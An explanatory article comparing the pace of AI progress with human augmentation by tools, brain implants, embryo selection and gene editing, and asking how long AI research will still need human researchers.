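# Whether AI will outpace human augmentation, and how long AI research will need people

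## The two forecasts and where they came from

Human augmentation is any technology that increases what a person can think or do, whether through biology, an implant or a tool outside the body. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do the thinking themselves. Both ambitions are about as old as the electronic computer. For most of that time, people have asked which will go further and whether scientists will still have a role in research once machines are good at it.

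The race forecast is that AI will improve faster than any technology for making people more capable. The handover forecast is that AI research needs human researchers only until AI systems can improve themselves. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* summarises the belief behind the handover forecast, that once machines match people at every cognitive task, they will take over the design of smarter machines, and human slowness will no longer hold back their development.

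The two forecasts often appear together, as they do in an article in The Conversation that replies to Elon Musk's suggestion that people might stay relevant by merging with machines. To support the forecast that AI will outpace human augmentation, the article cites slow progress in hardware that connects with living tissue, and claims that technology outpaces the development of the human brain "by a million to one". On how long AI research will need people, it says a person might at first fill gaps for the algorithms, for instance in decisions that depend on context, but predicts that there will be fewer reasons to keep the person involved as the technology improves. The article doesn't derive the million-to-one ratio, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since brains and software share no unit of progress. The argument about gaps is more serious and doesn't depend on the ratio.

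Either forecast can be true while the other is false. Suppose AI improves every few months while implants and gene therapies advance slowly, but each advance in AI still depends on a few hundred people who choose which problems to work on. AI would then outpace human augmentation without taking over AI research. Now suppose AI systems do take over all AI research, but each improvement requires far more computing than the last. If AI progress became very slow as a result, and biologists learned to raise human ability a great deal within a generation, augmentation would outpace AI even though AI research no longer needed people. Evidence for one forecast can therefore leave the other uncertain. The rapid AI progress of the past decade supports the forecast that AI will outpace augmentation, but people directed that progress, so it is little evidence of whether AI could continue without them.

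The handover forecast is also trivially true on one reading. If "can improve themselves" means "can do every step without people", then the research no longer needs people by definition. To predict something, a forecaster has to add that machines will reach that point, roughly when, and that more than a brief spurt of progress will follow.

### What counts as augmentation

Outside tools, such as writing, slide rules, search engines and AI assistants, are the oldest kind of augmentation. They change what a person can do without altering the brain. A brain–computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it. Biological change alters the brain itself through drugs, gene editing or embryo selection. People who hope for strong intelligence amplification, raising problem-solving ability far above today's highest levels, look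 mainly to biology. A pill that helps a tired student concentrate is also augmentation, but its gains lie within the normal human range.

A better AI assistant is AI progress for the company that trained it, but it also makes its users more capable, such as a physicist who uses it as an outside tool to check a derivation. If assistants count as augmentation, AI cannot outpace augmented people merely by improving, because they improve along with it.

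Let A be what an AI system achieves alone on some task, and T what a person and an AI system achieve when they produce one joint answer (chess players call such a pair a centaur). While T is greater than A, people with tools are keeping up. The difference can fall to zero, and then the person no longer adds anything. Some disagreements about the race come down to whether AI assistants count as augmentation. If they don't, the comparison is between A and what a person with an altered or wired brain can do, and AI may easily win that contest while T is still well above A.

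Brain–computer interfaces raise a milder form of the same difficulty, since much of their benefit might come from the AI they connect to. Biological change mostly avoids it, although AI may speed up the biological research.

### What it would mean to outpace

"Outpace" can have three meanings, and whether AI outpaces human augmentation can depend on which one is used. An AI system could be more able than an augmented person, it could improve faster from whatever starting point, or it could become useful for hard research at an earlier date.

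In an invented example, a person scores 100 on a scale of research ability and an AI system scores 10. Augmentation raises the person's score by 5 per cent a year, compounding, while the AI system's score doubles every year. The AI system improves faster from the first day, but it takes about three and a half years to overtake the augmented person. If solving a problem requires a score of 110, augmented people can solve it in two years and the AI system in about three and a half, so augmented people get there first despite improving more slowly. If the problem requires a score of 200, the AI system gets there first, in a little over four years, while augmented people need fourteen.

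No such scale exists, and "twice as able" has no settled meaning. Real systems are also uneven, far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The example shows only that anyone who claims one side is ahead needs to define "ahead" and, if they mean arrival, name the problem. Some biological methods do especially badly on arrival, because a modified embryo takes twenty years or more to become a working scientist, however able.

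### The forecasts in the early texts

The expectation that machines would overtake people dates back to at least 1951. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Alan Turing said that year that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician Good (1959) described how this could happen. People would use a good enough machine to design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

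The American psychologist Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, focused on partnership between people and computers. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, and his example was a fig tree and an insect that depend on each other, the tree to reproduce and the insect to eat. In his division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. In science, such an arrangement is now called human-in-the-loop research, in which AI does part of the work but people still supply a step the research cannot continue without. Licklider contrasted symbiosis with the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, whose designers had aimed at full automation and left human operators whatever they had failed to automate. Under the handover forecast, AI research passes through a similar stage, in which people do the work that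 has not yet been automated.

Licklider expected people and computers to work together for a "fairly long interim", but he conceded the distant future to "machines alone". He assigned goal-setting to people "at least in the early years". He took his date from an Air Force study group, which had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. He reckoned this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. The best-known early case for partnership therefore already contains a version of the handover forecast, with the timing left almost entirely open.

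Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, sought a wider kind of improvement. He defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He named four means of doing so: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his aim, but he did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence. On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of a trained person with tools and methods. He also thought it unlikely that native intelligence was the limiting factor in people's effectiveness in his day. Anyone who now expects the large gains to come from biology has to disagree with him about that.

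Engelbart's research strategy was a feedback loop in which his team should pursue the quickest gains first and use the added effectiveness to win the next ones. He recommended computer programming as the first task to improve. The strategy is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces AI systems, so that each gain helps to make the next. In Engelbart's loop, though, people remain at the centre and are what improves. Co-improvement, a recent proposal by Weston and Foerster to build AI that does AI research with people so that both get better at it, is similar. Engelbart also remarked that, in a sense, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been going on for centuries, since every new notation or method added to what people could do. He was thus counting the same advances as both AI and human augmentation, as happens with AI assistants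 now.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the handover. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. The definition does imply that the machine could design a better one, but it doesn't imply an explosion, because each successor could be a smaller improvement than the one before. Good's conclusion depends on self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up because AI feeds back into AI research, without faster growth in outside inputs such as chips and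 money.

Good's definition is also stricter than the handover requires, since a machine that surpassed people only at AI research would be enough to start the process. People who quote his remark about the last invention tend to omit its condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People might therefore still oversee the process after they were no longer needed to design the machines.

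Until that machine existed, Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together, as Licklider did for his interim period. Good observed that in chess the machine contributes speed and accuracy and the person contributes imagination. But he also noted that much of what takes imagination for an amateur is routine for a master, and he saw no firm boundary between the person's part and the machine's.

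Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good had compared machines directly with biological augmentation. He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would be a matter of expense. People could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women". Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but allowed that one might hold until those bred geniuses worked on the problem, in which case augmentation would come first and AI would go further afterwards. An associate editor of the volume that included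 the essay dissented, arguing that in some very hard fields, human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and by 1965 he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without it. This is a reason to distrust confident dates, including new ones, but it does less to weaken the argument itself, which doesn't include a date.

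### How a company develops a frontier AI model

Whether AI research can run without people depends on what the research involves. Companies develop frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, by repeating the same cycle of work many times.

The loop starts when a researcher suspects that a change to the network's design, or to the mix of training text, would give a better model for the same money. Someone then has to write the code, which at this scale includes software that splits one calculation across thousands of chips and keeps it going when some of them fail. Next, the team trains small models with and without the change, compares their errors and estimates whether the advantage would hold at full size. Many ideas fail at this point, and some that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Computing time is scarce, so running one experiment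 means not running another.

The full training run uses what has survived. In the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) to reduce the errors. In later stages, the model learns from worked examples and from reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check or that raters prefer. A run can last for weeks or months. The computation proceeds without human help, though engineers watch for faults and sometimes step in. Staff then test the finished model on fresh problems, look for dangerous abilities, and try to find out whether a high score reflects skill or test answers that leaked into the training text. Their findings inform the next round of ideas.

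Research judgement, or research taste, is the ability to tell which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It matters most in choosing ideas and experiments and in interpreting results, which may take up only a small share of research time.

In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, converting data. He once spent several hours on calculations to put six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. If the figure is right, a machine that did the 85 per cent instantly would make him a little under seven times as fast (1 divided by 0.15), but no faster than that while he still had to do the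 other 15 per cent himself. He also noticed that he had chosen problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible, so a better tool might have changed which problems he attempted. Similarly, a laboratory could give AI the tasks that fill most of its working hours and still be unable to continue without its people.

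## The case that machines are easier to improve than brains

The most confident defenders of the race forecast base it on engineering. Programmers can change a program and run it again the same afternoon, which nobody can do with a living brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended this argument since at least 2006, when he was drafting a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the draft, he predicted that building a 747 from scratch would be easier than scaling up a bird or grafting jet engines onto one.

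Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that agriculture, science and computers each made later inventions easier, and that people used the gains to build better tools and institutions but could never use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better neural circuitry. Even Engelbart's feedback loop leaves the brain unchanged. An AI system could use its gains to make these kinds of improvements to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be far steeper than humanity's has been.

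He also thinks intelligence could go well beyond the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they write computer programs with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. He sees no reason why building a mind should become much harder just past the human level. But improved brains could also go beyond that level, so this part of the argument doesn't favour machines. The case for machines depends on how easily engineers can work on them.

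Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer "No" in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T Ford went on sale. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, they write, but racing cars would come first, even if work on the horses began two to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

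The comparison between horses and cars illustrates the claim well but doesn't prove it, because it's unclear whether brains and AI are in the same position. Speed is a single, easily measured quantity, unlike research ability. Scientists can also use AI systems, whereas horses gain nothing from cars, so people with tools might keep up for longer than horses did.

### What engineers can do to a machine

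Neurons are slow compared with what physics allows. The fastest fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about a two-millionth of the speed of light. According to Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, each operation at a synapse (a junction between neurons) uses about 15,000 attojoules of energy, while the theoretical minimum for an ordinary computation at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules per bit. He concludes that a brain of the same size and temperature could physically run a million times as fast, completing a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

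Unlike the million-to-one ratio in The Conversation, this figure has a derivation, but it describes only how fast a brain-like device could run, not how soon anyone will build one. A faster mind also isn't necessarily more able. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog time. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

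The rate of improvement depends more on how long it takes to make a change and find out whether it helped. A team can train a small model with an altered design in hours or days, and run many such experiments at once. A trial of a drug that might improve thinking takes weeks or months. Researchers who altered an embryo would have to wait years before the child could take even a simple test.

Engineers can also read or overwrite any of a model's parameters, whereas nobody can read the strength of every connection in a living brain, let alone reset it. This advantage is easy to overstate, because being able to read the parameters is not the same as understanding them. Yudkowsky complained in his 2008 chapter that users of neural networks had no idea how the networks reached decisions, and researchers can still explain only part of what happens inside a frontier model. But a training algorithm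 can improve the parameters even though nobody fully understands them. The nearest equivalent for a brain is education, which takes years. Loading knowledge directly into a brain would require scientists to know the format in which it holds beliefs and experience, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they are far from decoding it.

Once a model has learned a skill, its owner can copy the model onto as many computers as the budget allows, and every copy has the whole skill from the start. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, list this among their reasons to expect an intelligence explosion from AI rather than from biological enhancement. Surgeons have to operate on each patient separately, and an augmented physicist can teach students what she knows but can't give them her ability. Groups of people don't make up for this very efficiently. Yudkowsky cites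 the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "The World", a large crowd that chose its moves by vote. However, a thousand copies of one model would all tend to make the same mistakes.

A company that wants a larger model can buy more chips, while the skull limits the size of a brain. It is less clear how much the extra chips would improve the model's abilities. In his chapter, Yudkowsky imagines a promising prototype that attracts $100 million and gets a thousand times as much computing power. He doubts its effective intelligence would rise by anything close to a thousandfold, though he admits he can't calculate the increase. As evidence, he compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have about three times as much brain and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region most involved in planning, and can do vastly more. He infers that the design of a mind matters more than its size, and that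 a little extra hardware can support a much better design.

New hardware also takes time to build. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI system avoids this delay by improving its own software and renting existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories. But the AI industry has so far relied on building data centres at enormous scale, so its progress has also depended partly on slow physical construction.

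Changes are cheaper to test in machines than in people, partly because researchers can control the comparisons better. A researcher can take two identical copies of a model, change one thing in one of them, and give both the same ten thousand questions. Neither copy retains anything from the test unless someone arranges for it to. People differ from one another, remember the questions and get tired, so a study needs many volunteers to detect a small effect. AI developers can also try a change on a small model first. Brain researchers can try a treatment on mice, but that can't show whether it would make someone a better mathematician.

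If a change makes a model worse, the developer can go back to the saved version, but a change to a brain is much harder to reverse. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* on brain implants, Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, points out that he can upgrade his phone at a shop, but a neural upgrade would mean going to hospital to have something removed from his brain. Someone who buys an early implant might be stuck with it while better ones come out. A change to an embryo lasts for life, and the child may pass it on to their own children.

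Ethics limits experiments on people more than experiments on machines. A failed training run wastes money, but a failed operation can disable a healthy volunteer, and an embryo can't consent to the risk. Doctors therefore try risky brain devices on people with serious illnesses, who have most to gain. Devices that work for these patients may do little for anyone else; for example, one that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is of little use to someone with working hands.

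People chose these limits, unlike the length of childhood, so a government could relax the rules on human experiments or put strict rules on AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want a halt to AI research. If they got it, machines would still be easier to improve than brains, but AI might not outpace augmentation.

### Algernon's law

Natural selection has been improving brains for hundreds of millions of years, so it has probably found most of the easy improvements. According to Algernon's law, a simple change that raised intelligence without a drawback would probably have evolved already. Yudkowsky named the law after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises after surgery and then collapses. If a single drug or gene seems to make healthy people much cleverer, the law is a reason to look for a hidden drawback, such as a higher risk of seizures. Engineers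 have worked on artificial neural networks only since the middle of the twentieth century, so there is no similar reason to think that the easy improvements have run out.

The law has several exceptions. One is that some drawbacks that mattered to our ancestors no longer do. A brain that burned more energy could have been fatal in a famine, but *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* counts higher energy use as barely a drawback today. Another exception, according to the overview, is that people's goals differ from those of natural selection, which favours whatever leaves the most descendants. A person might gladly accept fewer children in exchange for greater intelligence.

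Evolution is also limited in the changes it can make. It works by random mutation and recombination and, as Yudkowsky stresses, has no foresight. It can't pass through a worse design to reach a better one, implant an electrode, or supply a nutrient that the local soil lacks. Adding iodine to salt is a very simple intervention that has prevented intellectual disability in many regions at almost no cost, though it only restores normal development.

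The law also applies only to simple changes. Some people are far more able than others without any obvious disadvantage, so ordinary human biology can produce brains much better than the average. Reproducing such brains would mean making a great many small changes at once, which is what the genetic methods attempt.

Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record also counts against a strong version of the law. He finds no sign that gains in intelligence became steadily harder for our ancestors. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He uses this to argue that an AI system would get good returns from improving itself. But if brains were still improving at a steady rate when civilisation began, they probably also had further to go. Merely enlarging them might not achieve much. Strong selection can change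 an organ's size quickly, so if size had been all that was missing, Yudkowsky argues, the evolution of modern people from *Australopithecus* would probably have taken much less time.

### A comparison of cycles

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lead on this index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, or about once every seven weeks.

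Even if biologists safely enhanced an embryo today, the child would need 20 to 25 years to grow up and train as a researcher. If the lead in AI kept changing hands at the same pace, it would do so roughly 145 to 180 times before that person started work.

AI developers can therefore learn from their results many times before biologists would see the full result of one trial. This is strong evidence about how fast each side can learn, but no evidence about the level either side reaches, because seventeen tiny improvements would count the same as seventeen large ones. The leading system could still be worse than a competent scientist at choosing a research problem.

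The comparison is also less fair to biology than it looks. Each company takes longer than seven weeks to develop a model, and the gap between leaders is that short because several companies' projects overlap. Embryo projects could overlap too. If clinics started a new group every year, a new group of researchers would start work every year after the first long wait. But the biologists couldn't see how one group turned out as adults before designing the next. The delay also applies only to changes made before birth or in early childhood, since a treatment that worked on adults could be given to people who are already scientists.

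### AI's pace and the money behind it

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 on Epoch AI's index at its release in March 2023, and the company's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Astra, the rise was about 16 points a year, so the faster pace has continued without clearly increasing. However, points on the index don't translate into human terms, so nobody can say how many a good scientist would score.

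METR, which evaluates AI systems, has a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, up from about three and a half for GPT-4. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at a little over four months for a stricter measure that requires 80 per cent success.

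The measure has since reached its limit. METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The time horizon is therefore strong evidence of rapid progress up to early 2026, but very weak evidence about the months since.

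In a July 2026 note, two METR researchers wrote that AI capabilities had grown rapidly over the past five years and that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration. They thought shortages of data, computing power or experiments might each prevent one, but they didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

This progress has been expensive. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 per cent, from $410 billion the year before. Amazon has since raised its share to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, 2026). Much of this money pays for data centres that serve customers, so it isn't a research budget, but the same kind of hardware trains new models.

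### Objections to the comparison

Vinge expected machines to surpass people, but he thought augmentation was probably the easier way to superhuman intelligence. He argued that in people "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so building on what already works ought to be easier than first finding out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. He suggested a precedent in the conjecture that biological life began as an add-on to something more primitive.

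However, he mostly meant augmentation by computers. His list of promising projects included better interfaces, software for group work, the internet, and chess tournaments open to teams of people and machines. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He treated biological improvement of the intellect as a separate possibility. His argument therefore supports using outside tools much more than altering the brain, and those tools now improve largely because AI does.

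The comparison with the 747 is one reply to Vinge. A bird already flies, but an engineer would find nowhere useful on its body to attach a jet engine, and a working brain may be just as hard to add to. In his chapter, Yudkowsky also rejects Vinge's assumption that people must understand the mind before they can build one. He argues that the more computing power researchers have, the less they need to understand, and that natural selection is the extreme case because it produced intelligence with no understanding at all.

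Events since have favoured Yudkowsky on this point. Developers trained larger and larger networks on more and more text, and general abilities appeared without a theory of how people think. In a way they also took Vinge's advice, since training on text produced by human brains let them build, without surgery, on problems people had already solved.

A more serious difficulty for the argument is that AI has received far more money than human augmentation, so their past rates of progress are not a comparison at equal effort. Augmentation might look much less backward if it had received hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Defenders of the race forecast can reply that the funding gap is partly a consequence of the gap in speed, because a company that can test an idea this week and sell the result next year will attract investors more easily than one that has to wait for children to grow up.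 But regulation also contributes to the funding gap. Regulators generally approve treatments for illness, so a company with a pill that made healthy people cleverer would have no obvious way to bring it to market.

Extra money would also help some methods more than others. It would pay for larger trials, better instruments and more approaches at once, but with almost any budget, embryo methods would still have to wait for the children to grow up. Nobody knows how quickly a well-funded programme for treating adults would progress, and we can't infer it from AI's record. Both fields might also disappoint. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain in AI takes exponentially more computing, and attempts to raise human intelligence fail because most of that intelligence proves impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost.

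If augmentation came first, it might not stay ahead for long. Enhanced scientists would also be better at AI research, which may be why *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, concludes that most routes to superhuman intelligence probably end in machines. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might help AI developers before it helped biologists. Copying a whole brain into a computer wouldn't keep augmentation ahead either. *AI versus human intelligence enhancement* (2009), a reposted passage by Yudkowsky, points out that a faithful simulation needs far more computing power than the brain contains. By the time anyone could run one, AI developers would have that much computing power too.

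Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, estimates that the available enhancements would let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most, because research would keep improving the AI while brains stayed much the same. A person closely linked to such a system would soon contribute so little that the pair would in effect be an AI system. Shulman still sees some value in augmentation, because more able people might make better decisions about the first human-level AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares also want augmentation research to continue, because they hope smarter people could find a way out of the danger they expect from AI.

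Yudkowsky was less certain in the passage reposted in 2009. He declined to claim with any confidence that "Friendly AI", his term for AI that reliably wants no harm to people, was easier or safer to achieve than human augmentation, and said he might change jobs if someone found an augmentation method that was easier, safer and powerful enough to matter. This weakens the race forecast less than it seems to, because he was comparing augmentation with safe AI, and he thought AI that was not reliably safe would be considerably easier to build.

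## The case for raising human intelligence by biological means

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that genetics could provide an augmentation method powerful enough to matter. He co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that promotes genetic engineering of future children. He wants to bring about many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean.

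A standard deviation measures how far the members of a group typically are from its average. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115. Seven standard deviations above average would be an IQ of 205. If ability follows a bell curve even at the extremes, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above average and about one in a trillion is at least seven, so probably nobody alive has reached the level Benson-Tilsen wants. No existing test could confirm a score of 205, because there is nobody to calibrate the test against.

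He sets the target so high because he expects that AI more capable than people will destroy humanity's future unless someone first solves certain philosophical problems. He thinks today's population can't solve them in the time available, which he puts at some decades. He stops at seven standard deviations because larger changes to the way people develop would add unnecessary risk. But he doesn't show that the problems require seven rather than five or nine, and nobody knows how much better at research such a person would be. He admits he is guessing, and labels the table that compares his methods "made-up numbers".

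He prefers genetics because nobody knows which changes to a working brain would make it better at hard problems. Researchers can partly avoid this question with genes. They can compare the DNA and test results of a great many people, find the variants that are more common among high scorers, and give a future child more of them without understanding what each one does. Algernon's law is less of an obstacle to this approach, since the variants already exist in healthy people.

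### Polygenic scores and embryo selection

A polygenic score predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Researchers first estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the trait on average. To score a person, they count the copies of each variant the person carries (none, one or two), multiply each count by the variant's estimated effect, and add up the results.

Benson-Tilsen cites a published genetic score that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ. It predicts an individual's IQ only weakly, because IQs among people with identical scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. He estimates that genes account for over 70 per cent of the differences in IQ, in which case better scores could explain much more of the variance.

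Embryo selection is the simplest use of such a score. A fertility clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), takes a few cells from each, reads their DNA and transfers the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain, compared with picking one of the same couple's embryos at random, is

expected gain in IQ points = E(n) × √R² × 15/√2

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. R² is the share of variance that the score explains. The formula divides by √2 because one couple's embryos are siblings, which have only about half the genetic variance of unrelated people.

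With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 0.316 × 10.6, or about 5 IQ points. This is probably too high, because scores predict differences within a family less well than differences between families. Parents provide both genes and a home, so if parents with a certain variant tend to read more to their children, the variant will seem to raise the children's IQ even if it does nothing in a child's brain. Differences in ancestry and region can mislead researchers in a similar way. One couple's embryos have the same ancestors and would grow up in the same home, so the part of the score that reflects home, ancestry and region doesn't help to choose between them.

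The size of the reduction depends on the score. The last column of the table uses a purely illustrative assumption that half of the score's association with IQ comes from family circumstances.

| Embryos | E(n) | Gain at 10% of variance explained | Gain if half the association isn't causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 points | 4.2 points |
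| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 points | 5.4 points |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain, so embryo selection can't come close to raising IQ by 105 points, or seven standard deviations. Many couples also get fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos fail after transfer.

Small gains could still matter if many people had them. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, the number of people above 160 would roughly quadruple, because a bell curve falls steeply at its edge. That would take very wide use of IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant.

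Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can already buy. Nucleus Genomics charges $9,999 for embryo screening that covers more than 30 diseases and traits, including IQ, eye colour and baldness. More than 165 clinics worldwide offer it, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Financial Times report. Zimmer (2026) reports in The New York Times that geneticists have criticised the company's predictions of traits such as IQ as inaccurate. Parents who chose an embryo this year would see the full result in the 2040s.

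### Editing embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm cell or an embryo, so the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. Embryo selection can only pick from the combinations of genes that a couple produces, whereas editing could in principle add a helpful variant that neither parent has.

The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos do this badly. In 2020, Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used the method on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost a whole chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, nicks one strand and changes a single letter.

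Egli's team has since tried base editing on human embryos, targeting a gene that affects cholesterol and a pair of genes involved in making haemoglobin (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*). When they injected the editor as a protein and examined 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61 per cent had the intended change in both copies of the target, 23 per cent had it in one copy and 16 per cent had no change. Eight of 25 embryos treated this way reached a later stage of development. When the team supplied the editor as RNA, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions.

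Seven of the nine embryos the team checked for uniformity were mosaics, meaning their cells didn't all have the same edits. A mosaic embryo could become a child with the change in only some tissues. Mosaicism also makes testing unreliable, because the few cells a clinic removes may not match the rest.

The preprint, posted in June 2026, reported no large deletions. By September, when *Nature* published the study, the team had found some, though far fewer than with CRISPR. In some experiments every cell of an embryo had the intended edit, but Egli concluded that the method isn't currently safe to use for having children, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Jerabek, the first author, pointed out that an editor has to damage DNA to change it, so better tools may reduce the risk without removing it.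 In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), he adds that his team's aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way to modify children. Another team used base editing on human embryos purely for research, to find out what the gene NANOG does, according to Newcastle University's *First use of precision editing reveals role of master gene* (2026).

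Editing a few sites, even with perfect accuracy, would do little for intelligence, which depends on very many genetic variants. Egli told Zimmer that researchers could probably combine three or four edits in one embryo, maybe five, before the risk of failure became too high.

A simplified example illustrates how little five edits would achieve. Suppose that a thousand variants with equal effects account for 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, and that half of all gene copies in the population are the favourable version. Each additional favourable copy would add a little under a quarter of a point. Five edits that changed both copies would add about 2.3 points, and a gain of 105 points would require about 450 changed copies. An average person would have a thousand unfavourable copies to change, which also illustrates why Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary human variation contains enough material.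 However, gene editors can't make anywhere near that many changes in an embryo.

There are no approved clinical trials of edited embryos. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for three years. He says the three children are healthy, but nobody has evaluated them independently. In the United States it is illegal to use edited embryos to create babies, and a long-standing ban bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments (NPR, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). Many other countries also forbid reproductive use. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations proposed a ten-year moratorium.

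Investors are still funding embryo editing. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, raised almost $30 million in 2025 from backers who include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics in 2026 after her previous embryo-editing company, Manhattan Genomics, broke up in a dispute between its founders. Bootstrap Bio closed when it couldn't raise more money. Neither Manhattan Genomics nor Bootstrap Bio announced a scientific breakthrough. Preventive and Origin say they are working on disease, and Preventive says it will establish whether editing is safe before trying to sell it.

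### Repeated selection in cultured cells

Benson-Tilsen mainly hopes to do the genetic work in cultured cells before making an embryo. In one version, researchers would edit stem cells, grow new colonies from single cells, read their DNA, discard the faulty colonies and edit the rest again. An embryo made from one checked cell wouldn't start out as a mosaic, and researchers could in principle make hundreds of changes, a few at a time.

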